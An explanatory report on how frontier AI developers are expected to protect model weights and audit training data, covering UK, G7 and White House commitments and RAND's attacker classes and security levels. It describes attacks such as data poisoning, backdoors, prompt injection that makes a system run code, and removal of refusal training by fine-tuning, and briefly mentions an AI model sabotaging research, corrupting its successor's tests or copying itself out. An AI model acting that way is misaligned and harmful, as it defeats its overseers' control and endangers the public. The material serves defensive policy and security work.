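# Security controls and data input controls for advanced AI systems: what developers are expected to implement

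## What is being protected, and from whom

Security controls for advanced AI systems are the measures developers use to try to stop anyone from stealing, tampering with or disabling their models. Data input controls are checks on the data used to train those models. Both are among the nine kinds of practice that the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out for companies that build "frontier" models, the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The document appeared days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

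A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet it is a set of files that someone can copy. Its behaviour depends on data that the developer mostly did not write, and once deployed it processes whatever strangers send it.

### From raw data to public service

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose model into six stages, which overlap in practice. Different assets are vulnerable to attack at different stages.

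To build a training dataset, a developer gathers text, images and code from across the internet, buys more from commercial suppliers, and then removes duplicates and filters out harmful material. Since much of this data comes from public sources, an attacker can publish something and wait for the developer to collect it (data poisoning). An attacker who gets inside the company can also alter the dataset after it has been cleaned.

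In the next stage, pre-training, the developer runs the data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to produce a "base model". The targets at this stage include the servers, the training code and the algorithms, meaning the methods and shortcuts that make one company's training work better than another's. The software also saves intermediate copies of the model during the run, which a thief could steal before training ends.

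In post-training, the developer refines the base model with much smaller sets of examples and with ratings of its answers. According to the UK government's paper, these supplementary datasets have a disproportionately large influence on how a system behaves. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may therefore have more effect by altering a few files of ratings than by altering a large share of the training data taken from the web.

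The finished model is then kept in storage, in backups and on the machines that run it. Staff accounts matter most at this point, because an attacker with an engineer's password and permissions can look like the engineer. Forgotten copies matter too. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes to theft.

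Developers may use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes a risk particular to internal use. If the model helps build its successor, a rogue employee or a rogue model could corrupt the successor's training data, its training code or the tests meant to catch problems, and the damage would pass from one generation to the next.

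To offer a model to the public, engineers wrap it in a larger system with a chat window, web access, links to other software, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. The model now reads prompts, uploaded files, web pages and the results of tools. A user can write a prompt that gets it to do what its developer has barred (a jailbreak), and a third party can hide instructions in a page or document that the model will read (prompt injection). Serving the public also makes the earlier assets harder to guard. RAND notes that customers expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold it. Developers then update the model, often with the help of user feedback, and repeat part of the cycle.

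Some assets belong to no single stage. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists outside software libraries, experiment records and audit logs alongside data and models. Audit logs would not help a thief run the model, but an intruder who can edit them can hide what happened to the other assets.

### Weights, and why a theft is permanent

Weights are the numbers that training produces. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's general-purpose AI, passes information through layers of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this until the errors shrink. Together, the weights determine how the model responds to any input.

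RAND chose to study weights ahead of everything else an AI company owns, partly because of what they cost to produce. The weights contain the product of all the data, computing power and research that went into training. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 150,000 words for a dollar. Theft is attractive because the thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers, but might be able to work that out from the weights.

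RAND also argues that weights are easier to defend than the alternatives. They run to terabytes, so monitoring software has a chance to detect an attempt to copy them out, and few people need to read them in full. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many engineers need to know it.

Developers cannot recall a model once other people have copies of it. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, run and alter. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who saved the files still has them, and the developer cannot force a repair onto those copies. The same is true of stolen weights. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model and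 a Mistral model. However, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights by an intruder as of December 2025.

A thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Some are separate programs, such as a filter that screens prompts before the model reads them. Anyone running the model on their own machines can leave the filter out, which both the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) call trivial. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Removing these takes some work. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples in which the model complies with such requests.

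How much work this kind of tampering takes is an open question. Researchers are trying to build models that resist it. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harm and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability, though this was the company's test of its own product. Bengio and colleagues think the robustness of such defences is still hard to measure, and they cite research in which retraining on harmful examples disabled the safeguards.

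Open-weight models also limit what a thief gains by stealing a closed model. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at about a year or less. On these estimates, stealing the best closed model gives a thief a lead of at most about a year over what anyone can download for free. Whether that lead matters depends on what the newest model can do that older ones cannot, and on who the thief is.

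### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies the three traditional aims of information security to AI: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping sensitive information from unauthorised people, and the most obvious failure is the theft of model weights. Integrity means that data and systems stay authentic and uncorrupted. An attacker could compromise it, for example, by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger. Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker could disrupt it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

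Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the loss of integrity with a hypothetical case. Intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding assistant so that it writes exploitable bugs, but only when it detects signs of American software. The flaws are rare enough to pass for ordinary mistakes, and the developer takes nine months to find out. Tampering with conventional software would leave an altered line of code to discover, but this change is spread through the model's weights, which nobody can simply read.

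They argue that market forces take care of availability, since an outage loses money at once, that confidentiality has had partial attention, and that integrity has had too little. Their report argues for government spending on integrity, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the scope of RAND's study supports their point about integrity. The study covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and sets aside integrity and availability. The newer *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers all three aims and extends them beyond the models to research, software, inputs and outputs.

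### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ in ability and aims. RAND sorts them by ability into five classes and bases its scale for protecting model weights on those classes.

Amateurs are the least capable attackers, but their tools are better than many people suppose. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Criminals are more patient and motivated by profit, and they can sell what they steal or hold it for ransom. A rival firm may be less interested in the weights than in the methods behind them, which would let it build a comparable model.

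Insiders already have access, and may misuse it out of greed, grievance or conviction, or under pressure from someone else. Some intend no harm but are careless. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a lot, but shared a concern about insiders. Thiergart and colleagues describe a newer, distinct form of insider threat, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's systems. Their draft does not yet contain measures specific to this threat.

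States are the most capable attackers. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 alone, and an FBI director's statement implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A state intelligence service can spend years on one target and combine hacking with bribery or a break-in. The evidence about states is also the weakest. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what weaker attackers can do, but much less about what states can do. Many of the national security specialists among them reported that most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of known incidents will therefore understate the danger, by an amount that outsiders cannot check.

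Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, conclude that no single AI company can meet the threats it faces from states. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar concern on the narrower grounds that developers lack access to governments' classified intelligence about attackers.

### What a security control is

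A security control is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed, easier to notice or less harmful when it works. In its paper, the UK government sorts controls into physical, personnel and cyber security, and asks companies to plan the three together.

Physical controls, such as locked server cages and entrance vestibules that admit one person at a time, limit who and what can reach the machines. Personnel controls apply to people with legitimate access and include background screening, training and rules about who may do which job. Cyber controls operate in software and on networks. The *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes its members' approach, including encryption of stored weights, phishing-resistant logins and "least privilege", the rule that each person and program gets only the access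 the job requires.

A bribed engineer shows why these controls should be planned together. Screening might not have kept the engineer out, since people's circumstances change after they are hired. Encryption does not stop someone who holds the key. But if two administrators must approve any export of the weights, the briber has to corrupt two people, and if the system logs every large transfer, someone may notice the attempt. Security specialists call this layering defence in depth. RAND reaches the same conclusion by looking at how an attacker could get at the weights. It counts 38 ways, in nine categories, and strong defences against one category do not protect a company from the rest.

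### Two meanings of "input"

The word "input" often causes confusion in this field because it has two meanings. In everyday technical usage, it means whatever a finished model receives, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* defines it as the data or prompt that someone submits to an AI system. In governance texts, "data input" usually means training data. The UK government's section on "Data input controls and audits" covers only data for training and fine-tuning, and the same paper discusses filters on users' prompts separately, under the prevention of misuse.

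Training data and prompts need different defences. Training data changes the model's weights, so a bad document can affect every later conversation, and the developer should catch it before training begins. A bad prompt affects the task at hand without changing the weights, and the developer has to catch it within moments, while the system is running. Data input controls govern how a developer collects, audits, filters and documents training data. Input safeguards are checks on the input a deployed model receives.

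The same text can fall under both. A web page may be added to a training set one year and given to a deployed model as input the next. A customer who uploads examples to fine-tune a model is supplying training data, even though the model is already on the market. In its paper, the UK government therefore asks developers to audit those uploads too.

### Who sets the expectations

Expectations come from governments, standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and AI companies themselves, with research groups and non-profits supplying much of the detail. Some of these expectations are more binding than others. Voluntary principles cannot be enforced, and the UK government states that its 2023 paper is not policy that anyone must enact. A company policy is a commitment that the company sets for itself and can change. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety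 Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes how developers commit to stronger protection of weights as their models approach dangerous capabilities. A standard sets out requirements in enough detail for someone to check them. One example is NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an addition to it on behalf of a non-profit task force. A standard is compulsory only if a contract or statute makes it so. A law applies whether or not the company agrees, and a regulator or court can enforce it. Bengio and colleagues found that, as of February 2026, most initiatives for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

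## 2023: the first lists of expected controls

### The LLaMA leak and the White House commitments

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers it approved case by case, who could download the complete models, including the weights. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central store that a company could shut down. The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked.

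Meta had already sent full copies of the model outside its own systems, so nobody needed to break into them to leak it. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, and defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the result was worse than either extreme, because most of the public still had little access to the model while anyone with bad intentions could find it.

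In a June letter (US Senate, 2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and which safeguards were meant to stop the model from spreading further. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own machines and letting researchers send it queries. The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, but they thought Meta should have expected the leak, given how little protection it had put in place.

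In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Under the third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, and store and handle the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". They also promised to run a programme to detect insider threats, on a par with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. Under the fourth commitment, they promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses.

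The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promise to protect weights did not cover GPT-4 or Claude 2. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the scope in September 2023 to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

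It is also unclear whether the third commitment would have prevented another leak like LLaMA's. Giving complete copies to outside researchers seems inconsistent with limiting access to people whose jobs require it. But the commitment covers "unreleased" weights, and the White House did not say whether a model shared with selected researchers counts as released.

### Security practices in the UK and G7 lists

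The UK government's paper of 27 October 2023 went into more detail. Six of its nine processes corresponded to promises that many leading companies had made in July. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the UK government had asked companies to publish their own policies on all nine, and it lists policies from seven of them. Under security controls, the UK government listed eight practices:

1. Apply strong cyber security to the whole system, including its suppliers. A developer obtains data, software and hardware from trusted sources and holds suppliers to its own standards. It also tests its models against attacks such as poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data from a finished model.
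2. Know the assets and protect them. This means keeping track of models, data, prompts, software and test results, recording each version, and being able to return to a known safe copy after an attack.
3. Keep up with the risks. The company trains engineers and senior leaders in secure AI practices, and works out in advance what would follow if someone misused the model or it behaved unexpectedly.
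4. Plan for incidents. The government treats some incidents as inevitable, so it wants a written response plan and responders who have trained for attacks on AI systems.
5. Monitor the system. A drop in a model's performance may indicate an attack, or only that the model is meeting unfamiliar data, and the developer should find out which. It should also log inputs, since some attacks depend on repeated queries.
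6. Help users to stay secure. Developers make the safest settings the default, supply security updates, test models before release, and promise not to sue researchers who report flaws responsibly.
7. Manage physical, personnel and cyber risks together. A developer ranks its assets, identifies who might threaten them, and keeps a register of risks from which it draws up a prioritised plan.
8. Reduce insider risk. Responsibility sits with the board. The company screens permanent, temporary and contract workers according to their roles, and watches for security or personal problems throughout their careers.

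Most of these practices describe how to manage security and leave the choice of protections to the company. The government includes weights in the heading but mentions them in only the second of the eight practices. It does not repeat the White House rule that only people who need the weights should have access to them, so a company could keep a careful risk register and still let hundreds of engineers copy its weights.

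Three days later the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code with eleven actions. Action 6 covers weights more directly. Developers should store and work with them in a secure environment with limited access, to reduce the risk of both unauthorised access and "unsanctioned release". They should assess their cyber security risks, review their defences regularly, and have a process for finding, ranking and fixing vulnerabilities. They should also run a programme to detect insider threats, a measure described in almost the same words as the White House used.

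Action 6 of the G7 code extends the White House promise by covering algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights, and by applying its rule on secure storage to models already on the market. A developer can still choose to publish its weights, since that release is sanctioned. The corresponding principle in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, on which the code builds, is only a general call for security controls and does not mention secure storage, vulnerability management or a detection programme.

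### Training data: dangerous knowledge and personal rights

The commitments that companies made to the White House in July did not include checks on training data. The UK government added these checks as one of two processes that went beyond those commitments, and divided the process into four practices.

Before collecting any data, a developer should establish a legal basis for processing it, consider copyright, and consider collecting less of it. Pruning a dataset can improve a model's performance, and collecting less data reduces the chance of including harmful material.

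Before training, the developer should use automated tools to audit the data it has collected, and have people check the findings. It should look for information that might give the model dangerous capabilities, such as material on making weapons, and for private information, bias, harmful content and misinformation. It should also audit the data used for fine-tuning and for building safety filters, and examine the dataset as a whole, including where the data came from. The government says the amount and variety of data are simple, reliable predictors of risk, which helps when a more targeted search misses something.

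Based on the audit, the developer can remove harmful material or use some of it to train the model to refuse related requests. If the data represents some groups poorly, the developer can look for more data. The developer also uses the findings to assess risks before training, when there is no model to test. The government acknowledges that a model may still work out information that its developer left out of the data.

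The fourth practice is to let outsiders scrutinize the datasets. Datasets are commercially sensitive, so the government suggests giving auditors a synthetic version without the sensitive information, or a privacy-preserving way to examine the data. Developers can publish a general description of their sources and auditing procedures and share the more sensitive details with regulators.

Action 11 of the G7 code also uses the phrase "data input measures", but for different aims. It encourages developers to reduce harmful bias by managing data quality, keep models from revealing confidential information, and respect privacy and intellectual property. The guiding principles state that developers should support appropriate transparency of training datasets, but the code makes transparency optional, listing it among the measures that "could" be appropriate.

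Suppose a developer has a dataset that contains virology papers, home addresses and copyrighted novels.

The two texts differ most on the virology papers. Under the UK practices, the developer would check whether any of the papers could help someone make a biological weapon. The government recommends consulting biosecurity experts, because a layperson may not recognise the dangerous passages. The developer might then remove a few papers and keep the rest, which could be useful for medicine. A developer following only Action 11 would have no reason to make this check. The papers might raise a copyright question, but a freely licensed paper with no personal data would pass, regardless of what the model could learn from it about viruses.

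The G7 does address biological risks under Action 1, where developers should test their systems for these risks at several points, including before release. The two approaches therefore differ partly in timing. A UK-style audit might find the material before training, whereas a test under Action 1 can only detect a dangerous ability once the model has it. By then the knowledge is in the weights, so anyone who steals the weights also gets the knowledge.

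The UK government wants the developer to find the home addresses before training, because users can sometimes prompt a model into repeating parts of its training data. The G7 suggests using training techniques that preserve privacy, or testing and fine-tuning the trained model so that it does not reveal the addresses. Under the G7's approach, the addresses could stay in the dataset as long as the law allowed it and the model did not reveal them.

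The G7 encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyrighted content. The UK government tells developers to consider copyright before they collect data, but leaves it out of the list of things to audit for. Neither text settles whether a developer needs a licence to use copyrighted works such as novels, which depends on national law.

A developer could therefore follow Action 11 conscientiously and claim to have data input controls without ever having looked for dangerous information. The UK term also caused confusion. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and 13 colleagues reviewed the policies that companies had published at the government's request. They concluded that Anthropic seemed to have taken "data input" to mean only its users' data, and so had not described how it collected or audited its training datasets. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy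 enquiries*, the company had given its answers in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the government published its paper. That may explain the misreading, though the government says that it showed companies the paper before publication. Google DeepMind gave a more concrete answer, saying that its researchers had to submit a request to a dedicated data team before they could use a dataset to train a frontier model.

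### Technical guidelines from the cyber security agencies

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published technical advice titled *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Its 17 guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. In its announcement, CISA (2023) said that 23 organisations were behind the document and that it complemented the White House commitments. The document has a much wider audience than the earlier lists, since it is for providers of any AI system, though mainly those building on models that someone else hosts.

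Some of the advice is specific enough for an engineer to act on. As soon as a model finishes training, the developer should compute a cryptographic hash of its weights, datasets and checkpoints (copies saved during training). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes if any part of the file is altered. Anyone who later loads the model can recompute the hash to check that it still matches. This protects the model's integrity, which the White House commitment on weights did not mention. However, the check cannot detect problems that were present before the hash was computed, such as a hidden behaviour the model learned from poisoned data.

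The agencies also warn that a file of weights from an outside source can contain code that runs when someone opens it, so a company should scan the file and open it in an isolated environment. If an AI system can take actions, such as changing files, the provider should restrict which actions are possible.

An attacker without access to a model's weights can still reconstruct much of what the model does, or recover some of its training data, by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The agencies therefore recommend controls on the interface used to query the model, to detect and stop such attempts. They also recommend logging prompts, within the limits of privacy law, and protecting the logs as sensitive data.

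The agencies have a third concern about training data, which is poisoning. They want providers to check data, including user feedback, before using it, and to record where it came from. Such a check of the imaginary dataset would be meant to detect whether someone had altered the virology papers, and would reveal little about whether the originals were dangerous.

The guidelines place the main responsibility on providers, on the grounds that users usually cannot see enough of a system to judge its risks. If a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell its customers about it and advise them on using the product safely.

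### How much security, against whom, and who checks

By the end of 2023, developers had plenty of advice on what to protect, but no stated level of protection to reach. The White House signatories promised an appropriately secure environment, the G7 called for measures "commensurate to the risks", and the UK government wanted proportionate ones. A company could therefore claim to comply whether it had good passwords or an isolated, guarded data centre.

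The closest thing to a benchmark was the promise to protect weights as carefully as a company's most valuable trade secrets. That standard is only as high as the company's existing security. It also reflects what the company would lose, but a stolen model could do far more harm to other people than to its developer's profits.

There were reasons not to set a specific level. The UK government pointed out that practices were still developing and that some of those it listed might prove unworkable. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, but found the White House commitments so vaguely worded that companies and the public were unlikely to understand them the same way.

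The lists were also unclear about which attackers developers should defend against. The White House commitment mentions cyber security in general and names only insiders as a threat. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* notes that senior US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading models. The US government had already given AI companies security briefings about such threats. The UK government mentions hostile states as one possible threat, but leaves each developer to decide which threats apply to it. The NCSC and CISA likewise tell organisations to read the guidelines in light of their own "threat profile". A company that expected only ordinary criminals could therefore follow all of this advice and still be unable to defend itself against an intelligence service.

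No one was responsible for checking whether developers implemented these controls. The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, and the UK practices were optional. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which later ran a reporting scheme for the G7 code.

Outside researchers Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored six companies' published policies against the 42 practices in the UK paper, giving two points for a practice that a policy clearly met and one for a possible match. Anthropic scored highest, at 82%, and Meta lowest, at 48%, partly because Meta got low marks for securing model weights. None of the six had invited outsiders to examine its training data. The review was quick and relied on what the companies wrote about themselves. It also treated the UK list as best practice, although the government had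 offered it as a set of options.

Wang and colleagues later looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the 16 White House signatories had kept their promises. They scored weight security with three yes-or-no questions, on whether the company described its cyber security for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Eleven companies scored zero, and none scored more than two out of three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible, because these scores cannot average more than 21%.

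A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found poor security. The companies had never promised to publish their security arrangements, and they have good reason to keep some details from attackers. Several signatories develop few models of their own, so the promise hardly applied to them. Still, the researchers think that most companies could disclose more without weakening their defences, because for each of the three questions, at least one company had published evidence. All 16 companies had promised an insider-risk programme, but only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it had one.

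## 2024: measuring how well model weights are protected

In May 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* offered a scale for saying how much security is enough, which the 2023 lists lacked. RAND ranked attackers by the people, time and money behind them, and defined each security level by the attackers it should stop. A developer can use the scale to claim that it could keep out criminal gangs but not foreign intelligence services, which is more informative to outsiders than a claim that its security is "appropriate".

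General security frameworks had been moving away from fixed requirements. NIST's, for example, lets each organisation define its own. RAND thought this reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when a theft could harm the public. AI companies had also begun to publish policies that promised security in proportion to risk, without concrete plans for providing it. RAND acknowledged that fixed levels have a drawback, since a security team may work through the list and neglect weaknesses specific to its own company.

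### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND calls its classes of attacker "operational capacities" and describes each one by the largest operation it could mount.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | Level that should stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
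| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude the tools an attacker already has. This matters most for states, which build up hacking tools over decades and reuse them, so another attack costs them little. An OC4 operation also has legal cover and can intercept communications. RAND thinks the leading countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. An OC5 operation has people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and even the strongest states mount only a handful.

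Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher lacks a million-dollar budget and a team of hackers but already has access. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 is therefore the first level designed to stop a company's own staff. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2.

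RAND is less confident about the protection offered by the higher security levels. It says an SL3 system can "likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states.

### The nine categories of attack

RAND grouped 38 methods of attack into nine categories. For each method, it estimated the chance that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 security. The table gives one example from each category.

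| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking staff into giving up a login | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Undermining the access control system | Exploiting a flaw in encryption or authentication | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
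| Bypassing the security system | Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| AI-specific attacks | Using a prompt to make a system run harmful code | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching computers kept off the internet | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Unauthorised physical access | Getting past guards and door controls | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
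| Supply chain attacks | Compromising a service or device the company uses | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |

Most of these methods have worked against real organisations, though usually not against AI companies. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. In 2022 an attacker got into Uber just by deceiving its staff. RAND also found a criminal service that, for $400 a month, helps subscribers steal logins even where a company requires a second proof of identity.

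Undermining access control means attacking the system that decides who may log in. The SolarWinds intruders forged the tokens that Microsoft's cloud service accepts as proof of a valid login. A thief can also avoid the guarded system and look for the same information elsewhere. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street containing details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. The equivalent at an AI company might be a forgotten copy of the model weights saved during a training run.

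The AI-specific category includes an attack on MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into code and ran it. The attacker used a prompt to gain access to the application's internal settings. RAND counts prompt injection only when it makes a system run code, since that could be a step toward the weights. The category also includes working out a model's weights from its answers, which some experts thought very easy and others obviously infeasible. Researchers had by then recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way.

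Keeping a computer off the internet protects it less than people might expect. RAND cites a count of 17 malware families that reached such computers on USB devices over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. One expert said that classified networks, which should have no outside connection, accidentally made one about 300 times a year.

Physical attacks range from planting a small device to a military takeover of the building. The takeover is the only one of the 38 attacks that RAND rates at no more than 20% for an OC4 operation. Attackers can also get in through suppliers, as when those who breached the American retailer Target started with its heating and air-conditioning contractor. The rating for bribery changes most between classes of attacker, from at most 20% for a lone professional to 60–80% for a criminal group.

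RAND estimates that amateurs have a better than 20% chance of succeeding with ten of the 38 methods. It estimates that OC5 operations have a better than 20% chance with all 38, and a better than 80% chance with 20. Nine methods, including placing a spy in a job at the company, are out of reach for criminals and insiders but not for states. (RAND's text gives the number as eight, but its table shows nine.) A developer that prepares only for criminals may never have considered these nine.

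### How reliable the estimates are

The percentages are expert judgements. Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and four more had experience at such companies. Six were government national security staff, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. They scored the attacks, commented on RAND's drafts and debated the results in workshops.

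Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, so some scores may reflect the views of only a few people. RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. Some replied with ranges or in words, and RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion instead of a true average. RAND disregarded an expert's view when documented cases contradicted it.

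The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed much more about spying, physical intrusion and supply chains, where less evidence is public. The scores describe the situation in 2024, and RAND warned that seven of them could change very rapidly: those for the five AI-specific attacks, for deceiving staff and for guessing passwords.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several such steps, so a high score does not mean that the attacker would probably get the weights. A low score applies only to a single attempt. An attack that works one time in ten gets the lowest score on RAND's scale, but if ten groups tried it independently, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time.

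RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers had a better than 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it protects against. A company could therefore meet SL3 in full and still have no specific defence against an attack that has a 10% chance of working for criminals.

The scores are also for attacks on a weakly defended company, so they don't measure how well SL3 or SL4 defences would hold. RAND did not test its levels by attacking systems built to them. It says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, calls them "preliminary" in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

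### SL1 and SL2: ordinary good practice

For each level, RAND gives a "benchmark", a list of the minimum measures a system would probably need. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. A company might meet the same goal with different measures.

A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services sensibly. The company requires two-factor authentication at login, updates its software, limits each employee's access to what their job requires, and logs who has opened sensitive files. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy established security products rather than build their own, which would likely introduce new flaws. It considers SL1 sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

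At SL2, a company applies the industry's best practice throughout its operations. It keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, and tracks copies of them across its network. Staff log in with physical security keys, which resist phishing, and guards protect the data centres. Outside specialists review the company's security, and the company rewards people who report flaws. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for these two levels.

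### SL3: stopping criminals and insiders

At SL3, a company must assume that an attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or knowledge of a software flaw unknown to the vendor. RAND mainly recommends reducing the number of places where an attack could begin.

RAND wants developers to start by gathering all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, even at SL2, because a company cannot protect copies it does not know about. SL3 adds restricted central management and machines used only for the weights and the data that secures them. Staff also search the premises for intruders and unauthorised devices.

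RAND's benchmark calls for reducing the number of people with access to model weights. The experts disagreed strongly about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. For sensitive operations, the benchmark also calls for security reviews and approval by more than one person.

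Hardened interfaces make this disagreement less important because they let many people use a model without being able to copy its weights. Few people need to read the weights in full, so at SL3 even authorised staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. This software should offer a few simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible, since every extra feature could contain a flaw.

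An insider-threat programme deals with the remaining risk. The company tells staff that it monitors their work with the weights, trains them to recognise security risks and gives them a way to report concerns. Software checks for unusual behaviour, and people review sensitive activity. The company also sets up decoys to expose malicious insiders, since legitimate staff have no reason to touch them.

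RAND recommends that a well-funded, elite outside team test these protections. The testers should see the system's design and code, try to reach the weights, and play the part of a dishonest employee. Other tests should cover the buildings. The company should also check its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioners.

Finally, SL3 requires two independent layers of security, so that one undiscovered flaw is not enough to expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. Some of the experts wanted the SL3 benchmark to be slightly stricter and others slightly looser, but they disagreed far more about SL4 and SL5.

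### SL4 and SL5: defending against states

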